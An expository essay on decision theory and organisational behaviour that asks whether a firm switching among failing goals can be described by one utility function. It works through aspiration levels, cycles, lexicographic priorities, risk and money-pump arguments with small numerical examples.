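# Can an Agent That Switches to Whichever Goal Is Failing Have a Stable Utility Function?

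## How goal switching works and what a utility function requires

Goal switching is a way of pursuing several goals by working on one at a time. The agent has a level of performance it considers good enough for each goal. It works on whichever goal has fallen below its level, and switches when another goal falls below its own. For example, a thirsty animal drinks until its thirst is gone and then looks for food. A company with late orders uses overtime until orders go out on time, then starts cutting costs because the overtime bill has grown.

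Economists and decision theorists usually describe an agent with a utility function, a rule that assigns each situation a number such that the agent always moves to higher numbers. Writers disagree about whether one unchanging utility function can describe an agent that switches goals. Some hold that an agent without such a function will accept trades that drain its resources, and that competition or evolution would then remove it. Forecasts about how AI systems built from many parts will behave rely on the same reasoning.

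### Cyert and March's account of the firm

The classic account of goal switching is Richard Cyert and James March's book *A Behavioral Theory of the Firm* (1963). Cyert, March and Herbert Simon belonged to the Carnegie School, which studied how organisations decide when nobody in them can work out the best course. Pitelis (2007), in *A note on Cyert and March (1963) and Penrose (1959)*, summarises the book's core ideas. People have limited information and ability to calculate, so firms set targets and try to meet them instead of looking for the best plan. The market does not dictate what a firm does. The people in a firm also have conflicting interests that no contract fully settles.

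The claim about conflict is the one that poses a problem for utility functions. Cyert and March wrote that a firm's procedures for handling conflict "do not reduce all goals to a common dimension", or even make the goals consistent with one another (quoted in Gaba and Joseph, 2023, *Content and process*). A utility function measures all goals on a common dimension. If Cyert and March are right, nobody in the firm has or ever sets a rate for trading a day's delay against a dollar of cost.

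Cyert and March argued that a firm with conflicting goals can still function because it keeps the goals apart, so that they rarely clash. They called this the quasi-resolution of conflict. One way to keep goals apart is to attend to them at different times. Jonaityte and Warglien, in *Attention and organizations*, give the example of a firm under pressure both to keep production smooth and to satisfy its customers, which deals with the first demand and then with the second. Another way is to divide the labour, giving each goal to a department with little reason to think about the others. Spare resources, which Cyert and March called slack, also help, because a firm with enough of them can give each department what it wants.

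A firm that takes its goals in turn needs a way to tell when it has done enough on one of them. It can use an aspiration level, which is the level of performance on a goal that it counts as good enough. In *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice*, Simon (1953) gives the example of a man selling his house who regards $15,000 as acceptable, anything more as very satisfactory and anything less as unsatisfactory. In Simon's account, aspiration levels rise when good options are easy to find and fall when they are scarce. When there are several goals, an outcome is satisfactory if it reaches the aspiration level on every one of them.

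A goal's shortfall is how far performance falls below the goal's aspiration level, or zero if performance meets or exceeds that level. In Cyert and March's theory, a shortfall triggers a search for something to change. The firm starts close to the problem and to what it already does, considers possible remedies one at a time, and stops at the first that seems good enough. It then turns to the next goal with a shortfall.

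Cyert and March call this way of solving each problem local rationality, meaning that the firm works on one goal without weighing the effect on the others. Morecroft (1981), in *System Dynamics*, worked through a clear example, a simulation model that Jay Forrester had based on an electronics manufacturer. The department that orders new production capacity looks at one number, the current delivery delay divided by the delay the company regards as normal. At a ratio of 1 it orders nothing. Above 1 it expands capacity by a fraction of existing capacity, and the fraction grows faster as the ratio rises. The department never calculates how much capacity demand will require, and it gets no information from marketing. The marketing department hires as many people as its budget allows without asking whether the factory can fill the orders they bring in. Each department acts sensibly given the information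 it uses.

Real firms seem to behave roughly like this, though the evidence is thinner than the number of studies suggests. Greve (2008), in *A behavioral theory of firm growth*, argued that managers have aspiration levels for both their firm's size and its profits, and attend to the two in sequence. Greve's later review, *Structuring the situation* (2023), counts well over 200 studies of how firms respond to disappointing results. Most of them concern only profitability, so they show that firms react to shortfalls but not that they switch between goals. A smaller number of studies look at other goals, and find that firms with too small a market share change their market position and that firms that have had accidents improve safety. Greve concludes that the assumption that firms have separate goals and address them separately appears to be valid.

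Firms don't keep their goals completely separate. *Content and process* describes a study of airlines, where replacing aircraft models with poor safety records is expensive. The airlines responded more strongly to safety problems when profits were low, apparently because the two shortfalls together made managers fear for the company's survival. If a firm kept its goals completely separate, its profits wouldn't affect how it responded to a safety problem.

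### A firm with two goals

In a simple example, a firm wants fast delivery and low cost. It scores delivery performance (D) and cost control (C) in whole points, where higher is better, and its aspiration level for each is 10. The shortfall on delivery is 10 − D when D is below 10 and zero otherwise, and the shortfall on cost is defined the same way. The firm starts at (D, C) = (9, 10), one point short on delivery and just good enough on cost.

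The firm has two remedies. It can expedite orders by paying for overtime and couriers, which raises D and lowers C, or it can economise by cutting both, which raises C and lowers D. The sizes of the gain and loss may vary from case to case. In the simplest version, each remedy moves one point from one goal to the other, so expediting takes the firm from (9, 10) to (10, 9).

Whether the firm should make that move depends on which of at least three possible rules it uses to decide what to accept.

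Under the **turn-taking rule**, the firm bases its decision only on the goal it is attending to. For example, if delivery is short and expediting raises delivery, the firm expedites. If both goals are short at once, the firm needs a way to choose between them, such as a fixed order of priority or taking the bigger gap first, but once it has chosen, the other goal doesn't affect the decision.

Under the **veto rule**, the firm rejects any move that lowers performance on any of its goals. Expediting lowers cost control, so the firm stays where it is. It would also reject economising, because that lowers delivery performance.

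Under the **worst-shortfall rule**, the firm accepts a move only if it shrinks the firm's largest shortfall. At (9, 10) the largest shortfall is 1. Expediting would leave it at 1, but on cost, so the firm refuses. At (6, 10) the firm would expedite, because moving to (7, 9) cuts the largest shortfall from 4 to 3.

| Rule | From (9, 10) to (10, 9) | From (6, 10) to (7, 9) |
|---|---|---|
| Turn-taking | accepts | accepts |
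| Veto | refuses | refuses |
| Worst-shortfall | refuses | accepts |

Cyert and March's firm follows the turn-taking rule. Local rationality means that when delivery is the problem, the firm decides without considering the effect on cost. The other two rules require somebody to look at all the goals before every move, which Cyert and March thought firms avoid doing.

The veto rule has a further drawback for a business: a firm that rejects every move that would worsen results on any of its goals may make very few moves. In *Hoping for A to Z While Rewarding Only A*, Ethiraj and Levinthal ran computer simulations of organisations that had to meet many performance measures only weakly related to each other. Even simple organisations, in which employees' work did not interact, ended in what they call a performance freeze, because nobody could find a choice that improved results on every measure.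 The problem became worse the more the employees' work interacted.

### The no-cycle test

A utility function has to give a higher number to the situation an agent moves to than to the one it leaves. Suppose we draw an arrow from one situation to another whenever the agent would accept the move. If there are finitely many situations, such a function exists exactly when the arrows contain no cycle, meaning that no chain of arrows leads back to where it began.

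To prove this, suppose first that there is a cycle, say from X to Y to Z and back to X. The function would have to give Y a higher number than X, Z a higher number than Y, and X a higher number than Z. X would then have a higher number than itself, which is impossible. The same goes for a cycle of any length.

If there is no cycle, at least one situation has no arrow leading into it. Otherwise we could keep walking backwards along the arrows, and since the set is finite, we would eventually revisit a situation, which would make a cycle. We put a situation with no arrow leading into it first on a list, then remove it and the arrows that leave it from the set. What remains still has no cycle, so it too contains a situation with no arrow leading in. We put that one second and continue until every situation is on the list. A situation joins the list only after every situation with an arrow into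 it has joined, so all the arrows point forward along the list. If we number each situation by its place on the list, the number rises with every accepted move.

Computer scientists call this procedure topological sorting, and John Wentworth's essay *Why Subagents?* uses it for the same purpose.

The turn-taking firm fails this test in the simplest version of the example. At (9, 10) delivery falls short, so the firm expedites and moves to (10, 9). Now cost falls short, so it economises and returns to (9, 10). Because these two moves form a cycle, no function of D and C can increase with both. This cycle only wastes the firm's time, but if each remedy lowers one goal by more than it raises the other, the same habit can leave the firm lower on both goals than when it started.

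Something like this happens in companies. The Systems Thinker's *Conflicting Goals* describes managers who order staff cuts to save money while still insisting on revenue targets that require more staff, so companies let people go and then hire them back, sometimes as contractors. When Digital Equipment Corporation first tried to downsize in the late 1980s, its headcount swung back and forth over a year. A swing in headcount is weaker evidence than a strict cycle, because a company that has fired and rehired people has spent money and may have learned something, so it is not quite back in its old situation.

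### Accounting for refusals

An agent must pass the test to have a utility function, but passing is not quite enough. The sorting produces a function that accounts for the moves the agent accepts, while a full utility function must also account for the moves the agent refuses.

*Why Subagents?* shows the gap with pizza. Someone prefers any topping to plain cheese, and prefers pepperoni and mushroom together to either alone. Between pepperoni and mushroom, they keep whichever they already have. The swaps they accept contain no cycle, so sorting works, and it might give pepperoni a 1 and mushroom a 2. Those values imply that the person would swap pepperoni for mushroom, but they don't. Sorting could equally have produced the reverse order, which wrongly implies that they would swap mushroom for pepperoni. Wentworth calls such a function a "weak" utility function. It matches the agent's preferences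 where they exist and adds preferences where the agent has none.

Giving the two toppings the same number would mean that the person is indifferent between them and would accept a free swap in either direction, but the person in the example won't swap. Preferences like these are called incomplete because they leave some pairs of options unranked without treating them as equally good.

The firm with the veto rule is in the same position, even if we count a refusal to move either way between two situations as a tie. The firm refuses to move between (8, 9) and (9, 8) because either move lowers one of the goals, so these situations must have equal numbers. The same is true of (9, 8) and (8, 10), so (8, 9) and (8, 10) must also have equal numbers. But the firm would move from (8, 9) to (8, 10), which raises cost control to its aspiration level without lowering delivery, so (8, 10) must have the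 higher number. No full utility function can meet both requirements. The firm can still have a weak utility function, such as D + C, which rises whenever one goal improves and the other does not fall.

How much this matters depends on what the utility function is for. A weak function is enough to show that an agent will never cycle among its options, but predicting how it will respond to every possible offer requires a full one.

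### Some neighbouring ideas

To fit a utility function to a goal switcher, people often use state-dependent utility, in which the value of a thing depends on the agent's condition or circumstances. Food, for example, is worth more to someone who is hungry. For the firm, a point of delivery performance might be worth a lot at D = 7 and almost nothing at D = 12. So behaviour that changes with the agent's condition doesn't prove that the utility function has changed.

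Goal switching also partly resembles a lexicographic ranking, which compares options on the most important goal first and looks at the next goal only to break ties. A firm that ranked delivery first in this way would prefer (11, 3) to (10, 10), because it would always want another point of delivery. Cyert and March's firm instead turns to cost once delivery reaches 10.

A money pump is a series of trades, each of which the agent accepts willingly, that together leave it with less than it had. A cycle makes a money pump possible if the agent will pay a little at each step, because somebody can then charge it for every lap. If nobody charges the agent, the cycle is not yet a money pump, and if the agent stops paying after the first lap, it is only a weak one.

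### Who holds which view

Economists ordinarily assume that **a utility function fits**. Simon observed in 1953 that when a person had several values, economists usually imposed a complete ordering on all the combinations, which textbooks draw as indifference curves. A version of this view also appears in research on organisations. *Causality rules* (Mazzelli and colleagues, 2019) returns to March and Simon's older idea that a firm's goals form a hierarchy, in which lower goals matter because they help achieve higher ones. If delivery and cost control are both means to profit, profit can supply the common dimension that Cyert and March said was missing.

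The view that **no utility function fits and the agent loses resources as a result** comes from decision theorists and writers on AI who rely on what they call coherence theorems. *Why Subagents?* summarises these theorems as concluding that a system that doesn't maximise some utility function either throws away resources or can be exploited by others. On this view, the turn-taking firm's cycle is a defect that someone will eventually make money from.

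Simon, Cyert and March held that no utility function is needed. So did the economist Roy Radner, who studied managers who put all their effort into whichever activity is doing worst. They saw goal switching as a reasonable way to run an organisation that cannot compute the best plan, and they accepted its lack of a common scale. Wentworth's view is closer to theirs than the theorems might suggest. He argues that a committee whose members must all agree to any change can avoid exploitation without a utility function of its own, although he assumes each member has one.

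## The view that a utility function fits

An economist can accept everything Cyert and March reported about attention and still think that a utility function fits. A firm that works on delivery in spring and on cost in autumn may have changed how it ranks situations, but it may also have kept the same ranking while its situation changed. As long as the firm's aspiration levels stay fixed, one unchanging ranking can produce all of this switching, and quite simple utility functions are enough to represent it.

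### A function under which only the worst goal matters

Suppose the firm that wants both delivery (D) and cost control (C) to reach 10 ranks situations by

V = min(D, C, 10) − 10

where "min" means the smallest of the numbers in the brackets. V is zero when both goals have reached 10. Otherwise it is the largest shortfall with a minus sign in front.

At (6, 8) the largest shortfall is 4, so V is −4. Raising cost control from 8 to 10 would leave V at −4, because delivery would still be at 6. Raising delivery by one point would increase V to −3. At (8, 6) only a gain in cost control would raise V. The formula is the same in both cases, and D and C enter it in the same way, although an outsider who watched the firm in both situations might conclude that it used to care only about delivery and now cares only about cost.

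A firm that moves only when V rises is following the worst-shortfall rule, and V accounts for its refusals as well as its moves. For example, the firm won't move either way between (9, 10) and (10, 9), because both have a V of −1. Such refusals can all be ties, since any two situations that tie with a third also tie with each other. The veto firm's refusals could not all be ties, which is why it had only a weak utility function.

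Now suppose that expediting raises delivery by 2 and lowers cost control by 3. At (9, 10), expediting would take the firm to (11, 7) and lower V from −1 to −3, so a firm that maximises V refuses, while the turn-taking firm accepts. The two firms agree when they are further from their targets. At (5, 10), expediting leads to (7, 7) and raises V from −5 to −3, so both firms accept.

So evidence that firms attend to their goals in sequence does little to settle whether they have a utility function, because both of these firms do that. To tell them apart, a researcher would have to find cases where the remedy for the current problem would create a bigger one, and see whether the firm rejected the remedy. The capacity department in Forrester's model would accept it, because the department looks only at delivery delay.

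If remedies have no side effects, the disagreement disappears. Every move a turn-taking firm accepts then improves its performance on one goal without affecting the other. It can never return to where it started, so even this firm has at least a weak utility function.

V has one awkward feature. At (8, 8), improving either goal alone leaves the largest shortfall at 2, so V doesn't rise and the firm has no reason to start. The repair is to compare largest shortfalls first and, if they tie, compare the other shortfall. In whole points, with no shortfall above 10, the function

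U = −(11 × largest shortfall + other shortfall)

does this. The multiplier is 11 because the other shortfall can never add up to that much. Below is what happens when a firm starts at (6, 8), can improve one goal by one point at a time, and always picks the improvement that raises U most. Where the goals tie, it starts with delivery.

| Situation (D, C) | V | U | Next goal to work on |
|---|---|---|---|
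| (6, 8) | −4 | −46 | delivery |
| (7, 8) | −3 | −35 | delivery |
| (8, 8) | −2 | −24 | delivery |
| (9, 8) | −2 | −23 | cost |
| (9, 9) | −1 | −12 | delivery |
| (10, 9) | −1 | −11 | cost |
| (10, 10) | 0 | 0 | none |

The firm changes goals three times in six moves, and U rises with every move. The same utility function fits throughout because the firm's condition is already part of what U measures.

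### Goals in a fixed order of priority

Many agents give some goals priority over others. A firm might always put delivery ahead of cost, even when cost is further behind. It would first rule out the plans that miss the delivery target, then compare the rest on cost. This looks even less like maximisation, since the firm never weighs one goal against the other.

Mandler, Manzini and Mariotti (2012) proved in *A million answers to twenty questions* that choosing with a checklist is, despite appearances, nearly equivalent to maximising a utility function. A checklist is an ordered list of properties. Someone buying a used car might look for a price below some limit, then a manual gearbox, then a sports car. At each step the buyer discards the cars that lack the property, or skips the property if none of the remaining cars has it. Once a car is discarded, having properties further down the list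 can't bring it back.

An example with three tests shows why. Suppose the firm checks whether each plan brings delivery up to 10, brings cost control up to 10, and avoids weekend work. A plan gets 4 points for passing the delivery test, 2 for cost and 1 for weekends.

| Plan | Delivery (4) | Cost (2) | Weekends (1) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | yes | no | no | 4 |
| Q | no | yes | yes | 3 |
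| R | yes | no | yes | 5 |
| S | no | yes | no | 2 |

The firm first drops Q and S because they fail the delivery test. Neither P nor R passes the cost test, so the firm skips it. The weekend test then removes P and leaves R, which also has the highest score. If R were unavailable, the firm would choose P, although Q passes more tests. The scores agree with the checklist because passing an earlier test always adds more to the score than passing all the later ones, as 4 is more than 2 and 1 together.

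Three tests give eight possible patterns of yes and no, with scores from 0 to 7. Each further test doubles the number of patterns, so 20 tests give 1,048,576, which is where the paper's title comes from. Simon had objected that maximising utility often places an unbearable burden of calculation on the person choosing. Mandler and colleagues reply that someone with a million grades of preference could choose by asking only 20 yes-or-no questions.

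The reply is less helpful than it sounds. Although a short checklist exists for every ranking with finitely many grades, it may be useless to the person doing the ranking. V has eleven grades, from −10 to 0, so four tests are enough to reproduce it. But the tests would have to be something like whether the largest shortfall is 2 or less, whether it is between 3 and 6, whether it is 0, 3, 4, 7 or 8, and whether it is odd. A manager is unlikely to ask the last of these. Mandler and colleagues acknowledge the difficulty. They describe a rule for prescribing an antibiotic to children with pneumonia, based first on how long the fever has lasted and then on the child's age. The rule can be reduced to a single property, but only one that groups cases nobody would naturally put together.

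Every agent whose checklist always finishes in a finite number of steps has a utility function. A utility maximiser always has such a checklist for choosing among finitely many options, but may not have one for infinitely many. For example, someone who wants the largest number in an interval can keep discarding smaller ones forever. A checklist that finishes can still come as close as anyone likes to that person's choice.

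The theorem applies only if the checklist stays the same, which is the condition that matters for goal switching. Mandler and colleagues give the example of a shopper who considers the cameras on the top shelf first. This shopper could buy different cameras from two shops that keep identical stock on different shelves, and the theorem does not apply. The turn-taking firm's checklist similarly depends on its current position. It puts the delivery test first at (9, 10) and the cost test first at (10, 9), so it goes in a circle. A firm that always put delivery first would go from (9, 10) to (10, 9) and stay there.

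A firm that follows a fixed checklist can still alternate between goals. Suppose it checks, in order, whether its delivery score is at least 8, cost score at least 8, delivery at least 9, cost at least 9, delivery at least 10 and cost at least 10. If it starts at (7, 7) and improves one point at a time, it will work on delivery and cost alternately, starting with delivery, until it reaches (10, 10). If the tests have weights of 32, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1, the total weight of the tests it passes rises from 0 to 32, 48, 56, 60, 62 and 63. An observer would see the firm change goals at every step, although its priorities stay the same.

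### A consistent ranking with no utility function

All of these tests have a cutoff, unlike a strict lexicographic ranking. A firm that used such a ranking and put delivery first would give up any amount of cost control for the smallest gain in delivery.

If D and C are whole numbers from 0 to 20, the function 21D + C ranks every situation correctly. But the economist Gérard Debreu pointed out in 1954 that if both quantities vary continuously, no real-valued function can represent the ranking.

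Suppose such a function existed. For each level of delivery, it would have to give a situation with C = 10 a higher number than one with C = 9. The gap between those two numbers contains a fraction. The gaps for different levels of delivery cannot overlap, because every situation with better delivery ranks above every situation with worse delivery, so each level would need a different fraction. That is impossible, because delivery is measured on a continuous scale, which has more points than there are fractions.

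This ranking is consistent, since it has no cycles and compares every pair of situations. It therefore shows that the no-cycle test guarantees a utility function when there are finitely many situations, but not when there are infinitely many.

An aspiration level usually removes the problem. If the firm only wants delivery to reach 10 and then wants as much profit as possible, it can score one point for reaching 10 and add profit ÷ (1 + profit). For profits of zero or more, the second term rises with profit but never reaches 1, so no profit can make up for missing the target. This works for continuous quantities, but a checklist can't represent a strict lexicographic ranking of them. As Mandler and colleagues explain, the firm would need infinitely many tests of delivery before its first test of cost and would never reach cost.

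A ranking with aspiration levels can also run into Debreu's problem. If shortfalls vary continuously, this happens when the ranking compares the largest shortfall first and uses the other only to break ties, because the largest shortfall then has strict priority. V avoids this problem because it ignores the other shortfall.

In practice, companies keep accounts in cents and count late orders in whole numbers, so they can always write down a function like 21D + C. But the weight on delivery has to grow without limit as the units of cost get finer. With C in hundredths, it must be over 2,000 for each whole point of delivery, though a weight that large does no harm when outcomes are certain.

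### Strict priorities under risk

So far the firm has known what each plan would achieve, but real firms choose between plans that will only probably work. In expected utility theory, the standard theory for such choices, the agent gives each outcome a number and picks the option with the highest probability-weighted average.

Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, derives expected utility theory from four axioms about preferences. Completeness means that the agent can compare any two options. Transitivity means that an agent who ranks X at least as high as Y, and Y at least as high as Z, ranks X at least as high as Z. The other two concern lotteries. Independence means that an agent who prefers X to Y also prefers a gamble between X and Z to a gamble between Y and Z, if both give the same chance of Z. Continuity means that if X is better than Y and Y is better than Z, then some gamble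 between X and Z is better than Y and another is worse than Y.

An agent with a strict priority violates continuity. Gustafsson's example is someone who prefers two candy bars to one, and one to dying, but would not accept any risk of death, however small, for the second bar.

If death counts as infinitely bad, a single number can't rank different positive risks of death, as Smith explains in *How to Model Lexical Priority*. Suppose a doctor must choose between three drugs that cure a fatal disease but carry a risk of a fatal reaction, with probabilities of 0.2, 0.01 and 0.00000001. Any positive chance of an infinite loss is an infinite expected loss, so the three drugs come out equally bad. It works better to give each outcome a list of numbers, one for each goal, and average each number separately. The doctor then compares the averages for deaths first and chooses the third drug. This approach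 gives up continuity but keeps independence.

Ranking one goal strictly ahead of another has a large drawback as an explanation of goal switching. In Smith's example, someone who puts lives strictly ahead of headaches may not drive to a pharmacy to buy painkillers for a friend, because the drive has some tiny chance of killing somebody. This holds however bad the headache is and however many friends have one. Similarly, a firm that puts on-time delivery strictly ahead of cost can never make delivery certain, but it can keep raising the probability. It could go from 0.999 to 0.9999 by keeping a courier on standby, then hire a second courier in case the first falls ill. The firm would consider cost only when choosing between plans with exactly the same probability of arriving on time. Under certainty, it would have switched to cost as soon as delivery was good enough.

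Huemer (2010), in *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk*, argues that people with strict priorities have three ways to deal with this, all bad. They can let any chance of failing the higher goal override the lower one, but then the lower goal never counts. They can let only certain failure override it, but then the higher goal never counts, because almost nothing is certain. Or they can pick a probability of failure at which the higher goal takes priority, which Huemer thinks leads to paradox. Suppose the firm accepts up to a 1% risk of missing its delivery target and is considering two ways to save money, each with an independent 0.6% risk of making deliveries late. Either cut is acceptable alone, but together they carry a risk of about 1.2%, so making both is unacceptable.

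A firm that adds up its risks can reasonably say that the second cut is no longer acceptable once it has made the first. But if nobody adds them up and each department checks only its own plans against the 1% limit, as departments with local rationality would, both cuts go ahead.

### Counting a goal as met at 99%

Setting a limit does restore goal switching. If the firm counts the delivery target as met once the probability of meeting it reaches 99%, it will work on delivery until that point and then turn to cost. Lee-Stronach, in *Moral priorities under risk*, defends strict priorities in a similar way, by ignoring outcomes that are improbable enough.

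But the 99% rule breaks the independence axiom. Suppose the firm is choosing between two carriers. Carrier A meets the delivery target with probability 0.99 and leaves a profit of 1. Carrier B is certain to meet it and leaves a profit of 0. Both count as meeting the target, so the firm compares profits and picks A.

Now suppose there is a 50% chance that a port will close. If it does, the firm must use an emergency route, whichever carrier it chose. The emergency route meets the target with probability 0.985 and leaves a profit of 0.

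| Option | Chance of meeting the target | Expected profit | Counts as met? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.99 | 1 | yes |
| B | 1 | 0 | yes |
| A, or the emergency route if the port closes | 0.9875 | 0.5 | no |
| B, or the emergency route if the port closes | 0.9925 | 0 | yes |

The firm now picks B, even though the choice of carrier makes no difference if the port closes, and if the port stays open, the firm faces the same choice in which it preferred A. A firm that makes both choices can't be maximising the expected value of any one utility function. If A has a higher expected utility than B, then an even chance of A or the emergency route has a higher expected utility than an even chance of B or the emergency route.

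This reversal can cost the firm money, as a general argument from Gustafsson shows. Suppose the firm has booked B and knows it will be able to switch to A after it hears about the port. If the port stays open, it will want to switch, because it prefers A to B. The firm foresees this, so it knows its booking amounts to the third row of the table, which doesn't meet the target. It will therefore pay a fee, say 0.1, for a version of booking B that it can't change. But it could have had the same carrier for free by not switching.

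Ignoring improbable outcomes also creates a problem that depends on how finely the agent describes them. Smith imagines a huge pile of identical-looking pills, one poisonous and the rest painkillers. If the poisonous pill is improbable enough to ignore, the agent may give a friend with a headache a pill from the pile. But in a large enough pile, every other pill is just as improbable, so an agent that treats each pill as a separate outcome would have to ignore them all and would have no basis for a decision. Smith proposes ignoring abnormal outcomes instead of merely improbable ones. Thresholds on the difference between two options have a different problem, since they can lead to cyclic preferences.

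An agent that keeps a strict priority and gives up continuity is less open to exploitation than one that gives up independence. Gustafsson looked for a money pump against violations of continuity and found only what he calls "almost a money-pump argument". Suppose somebody offers to remove the last bit of risk from the firm's deliveries for a fixed fee of $100. The firm will pay however small the risk is, even if it is one in a trillion. But the firm still gets something for its money, the removal of a real risk, whereas in a true money pump it would pay for something it could have kept for free.

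Gustafsson grants that it may be less plausible to call this kind of payment irrational, but still finds the argument compelling. Whether it is compelling depends on how seriously one takes the priority. A manager who really thought that no sum of money could justify a late delivery wouldn't feel cheated. But it is hard to believe that any manager thinks this, because they would also have to pay a million dollars to remove the one-in-a-trillion risk.

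### Putting a price on failure

An economist can avoid all this simply by giving up strict priorities and letting each goal matter by a finite amount, as V already does. A firm that maximises the average value of V satisfies all four axioms, but its attention is less sharply focused. If it is equally likely to find itself at (8, 10) or (10, 9), V averages −1.5, and an extra point on either goal would raise the average to −1. The firm has a reason to work on both goals because it doesn't yet know which will be worse.

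The firm choosing a carrier can do something similar by treating a missed delivery target as equivalent to losing a fixed amount of profit. If the amount is 50, carrier A's 1% risk costs the firm 0.5, which is less than the extra profit of 1, so the firm chooses A whether or not the port might close. If the amount is 200, it chooses B in both cases, so its choice doesn't reverse with either amount.

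Such a firm still switches goals. Suppose deliveries have a 10% chance of being late. One courier would cut that to 2%, and a second would cut it to 1%. Each courier costs 1, and missing the target costs 50. The first courier is therefore worth 4 and the second 0.5, so the firm hires only the first and then turns to reducing cost. To an outsider, it would seem to have an aspiration level of 98% on-time delivery.

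A change in the price of couriers would show whether the firm really has an aspiration level of 98%. If the price fell to 0.4, this firm would hire the second courier. A firm with that aspiration level would not, because it already counts its deliveries as good enough. Cyert and March's doubts about a common scale need not worry an economist who only wants to describe what the firm does, since the firm's choices could imply a rate of exchange between its goals that nobody ever set. But the choices have to imply roughly the same rate each time, and separate departments that each look after one goal have no obvious reason to choose that consistently.

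## The view that no utility function fits and the agent pays for it

A firm whose departments choose separately may pay more for a point of delivery in one month than it gets for giving one up in the next. Many decision theorists and writers on AI think that an agent without a utility function loses resources in this way, and that anyone who notices can profit from the difference in price.

### Trading at inconsistent rates

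Eliezer Yudkowsky's essay *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017) uses fruit trades to illustrate the problem. Alice starts with 8 apples and 1 orange. She swaps the 8 apples for 2 oranges, then swaps one orange for 2 apples and another for 3. She ends up with 5 apples and 1 orange, so she has lost 3 apples and gained nothing. Her first trade makes sense only if an orange is worth at least 4 apples to her, but her last makes sense only if an orange is worth at most 3.

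The essay applies the same reasoning to a hospital administrator who refuses to put a price on life and cares only about saving as many lives as possible. Suppose he spends $1 million on a liver transplant that saves one life and turns down a $100,000 dialysis machine that would save three. If he did the opposite, he would save two more lives and have $900,000 left. More generally, if no dollar value per life fits all his decisions, he could save more lives by moving the same money around. He therefore has to act as if he had set a dollar value on a life, even if he has no figure in mind. Exceptions arise when single options are large compared with the budget, because he may have to turn down a good option that he can't afford.

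This directly challenges Cyert and March, who reported that firms never set a rate of exchange between their goals. Yudkowsky would reply that a firm can leave the rate unstated, but if its decisions don't fit any rate, it is wasting something. But he accepts that perfect consistency usually takes too much calculation.

Steve Omohundro, an AI researcher, made a similar case in a talk published as Self-Aware Systems' *AGI 08 Talk The Basic AI Drives* (2009). He counted a system as exploited if it loses resources and gets no compensating benefit "according to its own values". By this definition, a firm that spends more on couriers than an outsider would isn't exploited if it cares that much about delivery. Yudkowsky borrows Omohundro's example of someone who prefers Berkeley to San Francisco, San Jose to Berkeley, and San Francisco to San Jose. This person will waste a lot of time on taxi rides,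 even if every driver charges a fair price.

### A firm that gets worse at both goals

The turn-taking firm can lose in the same way. Suppose expediting raises delivery by 2 points and lowers cost control by 3, while economising raises cost control by 2 and lowers delivery by 3. The firm accepts the remedy that improves whichever goal has the larger shortfall.

| Situation (D, C) | Shortfall on delivery | Shortfall on cost | Remedy | Next situation |
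|---|---|---|---|---|
| (9, 10) | 1 | 0 | expedite | (11, 7) |
| (11, 7) | 0 | 3 | economise | (8, 9) |
| (8, 9) | 2 | 1 | expedite | (10, 6) |
| (10, 6) | 0 | 4 | economise | (7, 8) |

Each pair of moves lowers the firm's score on both goals by one point, even though nobody is cheating the firm and each remedy improves the goal it is meant to improve. After nine pairs, the firm would be at (0, 1).

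No utility function that increases with both goals can represent this firm. The firm moves from (9, 10) to (11, 7) and then to (8, 9), so the function would have to rank (11, 7) above (9, 10) and (8, 9) above (11, 7), which puts (8, 9) above (9, 10). But (9, 10) is better on both goals, so any function that increases with both must rank it above (8, 9).

The proof still holds if the rate of exchange between the two goals varies, as it would if a point of delivery were worth more when delivery is short. It assumes only that the firm is better off when both goals improve.

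The firm hasn't yet gone through a cycle, though, because it never returns to an earlier situation. Each remedy lowers D + C by 1, so −(D + C) rises with every move and qualifies as a weak utility function, but one that describes a firm trying to do as badly as possible.

Even this function fails if somebody offers the firm, at (8, 9), free software that would add a point to both delivery and cost control. The firm is attending to delivery, which the software improves, so it accepts and returns to (9, 10). Its choices now form a cycle, from (9, 10) to (11, 7) to (8, 9) and back, so no function of D and C can fit them, whether or not it increases with both goals.

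The proof doesn't rule out functions that also depend on other things. One such function is the number of moves the firm has made so far, which rises with every move. But that function would fit any agent, whatever it did, so we can't use it to learn what this firm wants.

### Selling the moves to the firm

A trader could profit by supplying the two remedies. Suppose one van adds a point of delivery and $1,000 adds a point of cost control. The trader sells the firm two vans for $3,000 when delivery is short, then buys three vans back for $2,000 when cost control is short. The firm has now lost one van and $1,000 to the trader. If the firm's ordinary improvements bring in one van and $1,000 every quarter, the trader can take them every quarter, and the firm will make no progress.

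These prices are mild. The turn-taking firm ignores cost completely while it attends to delivery, so it would also pay $50,000 for a single van if it had the money. When an agent ignores one of its goals, there is no limit to how much of that goal it will give up, whereas slightly inconsistent rates would lose it only the difference between them.

The firm loses money even without a trader. *Revealed preference with optimal transport* (Lanier, Polisson and Quah, 2024) proves a general result of this kind for shoppers. In its example, a shopper buys 1 unit of the first good and 2 of the second when the prices are $1 and $2. Later the prices are $2 and $1, and the shopper buys 2 units of the first good and 1 of the second. Each basket costs $5, but the other basket would have cost $4 each time. A trader who sells the shopper the $5 basket and buys the $4 one makes $1 each time, and finishes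 with the same stock as at the start. Without the trader, the shopper still spends $10 on goods that would have cost $8 if bought in the opposite order.

The theorem shows that, for any record of prices and purchases, the most a trader could extract equals the amount the shopper overspent, judged by the utility function that makes that amount smallest. The function must be continuous and always rise with more of each good, with each further unit adding no more utility than the one before. In the long run, a trader who knows only how often each set of prices and each basket comes up can earn as much as one who could foresee everything.

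A shopper passes the test only if their choices maximise a utility function minus a constant multiple of the money spent, so some shoppers who maximise an ordinary utility function within a budget would fail.

The agent's losses may be small in practice. In *The Money Pump as a Measure of Revealed Preference Violations* (2011), Echenique, Lee and Shum applied a related measure to records of household spending on food. They found many inconsistencies, but a trader could have made only a little money from most of them. Allowing for errors in the data, they could not reject the hypothesis that the shoppers were rational. These results are less reassuring about firms, which may have one department that ignores price and another that ignores quality. Households buying food aren't usually divided this way.

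### Ignoring side effects

Switching attention between goals does not itself cause these losses. If each remedy raised its own goal by 3 and lowered the other by only 2, the same turn-taking firm would go from (9, 10) to (12, 8) and then to (10, 11). It would have gained a point on each goal, and it could stop there because both would be good enough.

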